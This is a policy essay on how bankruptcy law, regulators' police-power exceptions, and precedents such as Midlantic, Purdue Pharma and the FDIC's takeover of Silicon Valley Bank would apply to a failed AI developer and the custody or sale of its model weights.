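A company can't pay more than it has. If a developer has $50 billion in assets that a court can reach and its model causes $500 billion of harm, it bears at most a tenth of the loss. Where p is the probability of the harm, H its size and A the reachable assets, the developer's expected loss is

p × min(H, A)

Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point. It prevents an expected $5 billion of harm, so it is worth buying. But it saves the developer only $500 million (1% of $50 billion), so a company that cared only about its own losses would not buy it.

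Compulsory insurance would increase the money available, but probably not to $500 billion. The owners of all US nuclear reactors together provide only about $16 billion of cover. Courts could instead punish near misses, which a developer can afford to pay for, but they are unlikely to award enough. If ten near misses happened for every catastrophe, courts would have to award $45 billion for each one to make up the missing $450 billion, even though almost nobody was hurt. Damages therefore can't replace orders issued before the harm occurs.

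### Who gets paid

When a company can't pay everyone, lenders with collateral are paid first, up to the collateral's value. Victims with ordinary damages claims share what remains with other unsecured creditors, and shareholders are paid last. In the hypothetical example below, the developer's property sells for $50 billion, including $15 billion for the model weights. The lenders' collateral is the developer's data centres, which are worth at least as much as the lenders are owed. The only other creditors are the victims and a government that is owed a fine.

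| Claimant | Claim | Payment if the weights are sold | Payment if the weights are destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Costs of the bankruptcy | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Victims | $500 billion | $29 billion (5.8%) | $14 billion (2.8%) |
| Government, for a fine | $2 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Shareholders | Whatever remains | 0 | 0 |

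The government collects nothing because, in a liquidation, fines that don't compensate for an actual loss rank behind ordinary claims. The shareholders lose everything once the victims' claims reach $29 billion, so the remaining $471 billion in claims gives them no further reason to be careful. Destroying the weights reduces the victims' compensation by about half.

### How a bankruptcy would proceed

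The company can start a bankruptcy case itself, even if it is still solvent. Creditors can force one if the company is generally failing to pay its debts. This normally takes three creditors whose undisputed claims exceed the value of any collateral securing them by a total of at least $21,050. A safety agency can't start a case just because a model is dangerous.

Under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, the company tries to reorganise, and its managers usually stay in charge unless the judge replaces them with a trustee for a reason such as fraud or gross mismanagement. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over immediately and sells the company's property. A developer whose executives had ignored a containment failure could therefore file under Chapter 11 and keep those executives in control of the weights, at least at first.

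A company that files a bankruptcy petition and pays a fee triggers the automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits and debt collection against it. In the 1997 *Dissent From Procedural Recommendations to the Bankruptcy Code*, Shepard, a member of a federal commission on bankruptcy law, called the stay "the most powerful injunction provided by law" without a prior hearing.

Buchanan's *Police and Regulatory Powers, Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code* quotes the exception for governments, which lets a governmental unit start or continue a case to enforce its "police and regulatory power". The government can also enforce the resulting judgment unless it is a money judgment. California could therefore continue its lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion against a bankrupt OpenAI and enforce an injunction, but it would have to wait with other creditors to collect penalties. The four nonprofits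 are private plaintiffs, so they could not rely on the exception and would need the bankruptcy judge's permission to continue against a bankrupt developer.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* lists cases in which courts applied the exception. In one, a bankruptcy judge temporarily blocked the Federal Aviation Administration from revoking a bankrupt airline's operating certificate, but a higher court upheld the revocation. Agencies have also used the exception to establish how much a company owes, though it doesn't let them collect the money. The exception doesn't require imminent danger, and it depends on the purpose of the law rather than the government's motive for enforcing it.

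The exception used to be weaker for seizures. Shepard complained that an agency risked sanctions if it seized diseased livestock or hazardous materials from a bankrupt company without the bankruptcy court's permission. In 1998, in the law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress extended the exception to cover taking control of the company's property. An agency with a valid order could therefore put a bankrupt developer's weights in sealed storage without asking the bankruptcy judge first.

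The exception only removes an obstacle, so the agency still needs another law that lets it seal the weights. A bankruptcy judge can also issue a separate injunction against the agency if its action threatens the case. Shepard counted about 35 published decisions on such injunctions and argued that the injunctions delayed enforcement even when the government eventually won, so an agency should be ready to appeal the day one is issued.

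### Selling the most dangerous asset

A trustee's job is to turn the company's property into money for its creditors. The trustee must obey the law but has no general duty to protect the public from a lawful sale. A developer's model weights may be both its most valuable and its most dangerous asset, so creditors would probably object if the trustee refused the highest bidder on safety grounds alone.

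It isn't always clear what the trustee may sell. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) notes that a developer's own code and data may be combined with components that it licenses or that depend on other companies' infrastructure. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* warns that selling user data in bankruptcy may not override European or Californian privacy law. There is little precedent. The parent of the software company Builder.ai entered Chapter 7 in Delaware in June 2025, but Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that the case was mostly about alleged fraud and settled little about weights.

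The government would have a stronger case for using export controls here than in the June dispute, because sending the weights to a foreign buyer transfers the file itself. It would still have to show that the regulations cover the weights. It could then use an "is informed" letter to require a licence before the trustee gave any foreign bidder a copy.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review a foreign purchase of an American business, including one in bankruptcy, and the President can block it. When the battery maker A123 Systems failed in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it with the committee's approval, but an American company bought its military business. A trustee could divide an AI developer in the same way and keep the most dangerous model out of the foreign sale. However, a foreign buyer that took only the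 weights, without staff or customers, might argue that it had bought a file rather than a business, which could put the sale outside the committee's authority.

Neither measure stops a careless American buyer. For that, a government would have to ask the bankruptcy judge to attach conditions to the sale:

- Bidders test the model through a hosted service and don't receive a copy before the sale closes.
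- The buyer accepts every safety order already in force and proves that it can protect the weights from theft.
- The buyer can't publish the weights or resell them without the court's approval.
- The same conditions apply to a lender that takes the weights in exchange for its debt.
- If no bidder qualifies, the weights stay in sealed storage at the expense of the bankruptcy estate (the company's property during the case) until the judge decides whether to destroy them.

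These conditions lower the price, but the court should disregard part of that loss. A buyer who would pay more to run the model without filters is paying extra for its dangerous capabilities. Some of the $15 billion in the example might reflect that premium, and creditors have a weak claim to it.

Delaying the sale by a year might similarly remove most of the extra danger from selling the weights, along with most of their price, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Creditors will want a fast sale because newer models quickly make an old one less valuable. The government could also buy the weights and seal them. That would cost taxpayers up to $15 billion in the example, but the victims would receive the full $29 billion.

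### The contaminated oil case

The closest precedent is *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 1986. Quanta Resources processed waste oil. It had accepted more than 400,000 gallons contaminated with PCBs, which are highly toxic and can cause cancer, at its New Jersey site, and it stored another 70,000 gallons in leaking containers in New York. Quanta went bankrupt in 1981, and cleaning up the New York property would have cost more than the property was worth.

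The Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee abandon property that is a burden or has little value. Quanta's trustee abandoned the New York site, removed its 24-hour guard and shut down its fire-suppression system. New York then spent about $2.5 million decontaminating the site. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* argued that health and safety law still applies when a trustee abandons hazardous waste.

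The majority largely agreed. It held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". A bankruptcy court that allows abandonment must set conditions that adequately protect the public. But in a footnote, the majority called the rule narrow and excluded "speculative or indeterminate" future violations. The four dissenters thought warning the authorities would usually be enough, though they would probably have stopped a trustee from abandoning dynamite on a furnace in a school basement.

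The ruling would apply most directly if a developer's weights were worthless to its creditors, perhaps because an order banned their use and secure storage was expensive. A trustee might then dismiss the security staff to save money, much as Quanta's trustee removed the guard. A state could cite *Midlantic* and ask the judge to keep the protection in place. The danger would be greater in one respect than at Quanta's sites, because weights, unlike contaminated oil, can be copied.

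The ruling helps the state less when the weights are valuable, because the trustee will sell them rather than abandon them. The state could instead use another statute the Court cited, which requires a trustee to manage property according to state law. Either way, the state needs a safety law that covers the weights. California's SB 53 is the closest to such a law, because it makes large developers follow their own published rules for protecting unreleased weights. A trustee might argue that SB 53 doesn't apply because a company in liquidation is no longer a frontier developer. Congress or a state could settle this by requiring anyone who holds such weights to secure them.

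The state would also have to identify the hazard. Inspectors could measure the PCBs in Quanta's oil, but a court would have to infer from a biology model's test results what a malicious user could do with it. A cyber model that had repeatedly taken over realistic networks would fit more easily within the footnote.

Lower courts disagree about how much *Midlantic* requires. JD Supra's *A Bankruptcy Trustee's Power to Abandon* describes one group of decisions that requires full compliance with environmental law before abandonment and another that requires less. Under the less demanding approach, a trustee might only have to keep the weights safe for a few weeks and notify the authorities, so an agency should be ready to take custody.

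### Purdue Pharma

Purdue Pharma, which sold the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits over its part in the opioid epidemic. According to Midpage's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2024), the Sackler family, which owned the company, had taken out about $11 billion before the filing. The Sacklers, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, offered to return about $4.3 billion over several years, and later as much as $6 billion, if the court permanently protected them from opioid lawsuits.

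The bankruptcy court approved Purdue Pharma's reorganisation plan over the objections of thousands of victims, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Supreme Court Reverses Purdue* reports that the Supreme Court rejected the plan 5–4 on 27 June 2024. The Court held that a reorganisation plan can't cancel claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants agree. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P* explains that the Sacklers wanted broader protection than a bankrupt person could get, without offering anything close to all their assets.

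The next plan released the Sacklers only from the claims of creditors who consented. Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* reports that the family will pay about $6.5 billion over 15 years, and that creditors who refused the release would receive a smaller payment. More than 99% of voting creditors supported the plan. Individuals and families will share roughly $850 million, about 11% of the $7.4 billion settlement, and most of the rest will go towards reducing opioid addiction.

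The court confirmed the plan in November 2025. 1stOncology's *Purdue Pharma dissolves in bankruptcy, names board of nonprofit successor* notes that Purdue's criminal sentencing removed the last obstacle, and the plan took effect on 1 May 2026. The court had temporarily barred many lawsuits against the Sacklers and others connected to the company. Purdue Pharma's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026) confirms that this bar ended the same day, so claimants who did not release these parties can now sue them.

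Purdue's business went to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which will make treatments for addiction and overdose. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) reports that excess revenue will go to state and local governments and a foundation to fight the opioid epidemic. A court could also approve the transfer of an AI developer to an owner with a public purpose. That owner could keep the model running for hospitals, add stronger filters and pay its profits to victims.

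Most AI developers don't have owners like Purdue Pharma's Sackler family, who took out $11 billion. Their investors have mostly put money in, so victims may find little to recover from anyone except a rich parent company. Drug regulators also oversee Knoa, Purdue's successor, while a reorganised AI developer would need no federal licence. Purdue's bankruptcy lasted almost seven years. A court can take that long to divide money, but someone has to control an AI developer's weights from the first day of the case.

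### Taking over a failed bank

Banks can't use ordinary bankruptcy, partly because it is too slow. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally becomes the receiver of a failed bank and immediately takes control of its property, with very little interference from courts. Large banks also have to file plans in advance for how the FDIC could keep them running or sell them.

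In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day. California's regulator closed the bank the next morning, a Friday, and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The government at first protected only insured deposits in full, but on Sunday it promised to cover all deposits. A temporary bank under FDIC control opened on Monday with a new chief executive. The FDIC offered staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay. Two weeks later, another bank bought most of the business. Customers kept their money, but shareholders lost their investments. The FDIC initially estimated that its insurance fund, which banks pay for, would lose about $20 billion.

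The rescue was partly improvised, but the FDIC had legal power, money and experienced staff before the crisis began. An equivalent for AI would need:

- A law that allows a takeover when a developer can no longer contain its models or pay to secure them, even if it still has some cash.
- An advance plan, updated for each new frontier model, that lists every copy of the weights, the people who control access, the agents at work and the customers who can't do without the service.
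- A public receiver with engineers who could start the same day, and authority to pay existing staff to stay.
- A fund from the industry. If running a developer's service without any training cost $1 billion a month, six months would cost $6 billion. Five developers could raise that in five years by paying $240 million each a year.
- Power to reject buyers and to seal or destroy the weights, with a rule for what creditors receive in return.

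The analogy is weakest on the last point. Deposits are safe in any sound bank, so the FDIC mainly has to find a buyer with enough money. A receiver for an AI developer might find no buyer who could both afford the weights and be trusted with them.

No detailed public proposal for such a system appears to exist, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed part of one. ARI (2026) calls for binding safety standards for a handful of well-resourced developers, with the government independently checking that the developers meet them. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. As an example, ARI describes a team of 10 to 12 government examiners working permanently inside a "systemically important" developer, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. The team would supervise the company rather than take it over, but it could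 tell a receiver where the weights are and who can access them.

Until Congress creates a receiver for AI developers, an agency that sees a developer running out of money should try to get an order securing the model weights before the developer files for bankruptcy. The safety exception would let the agency keep enforcing the order after the filing, and every bidder would know about the order before making an offer.
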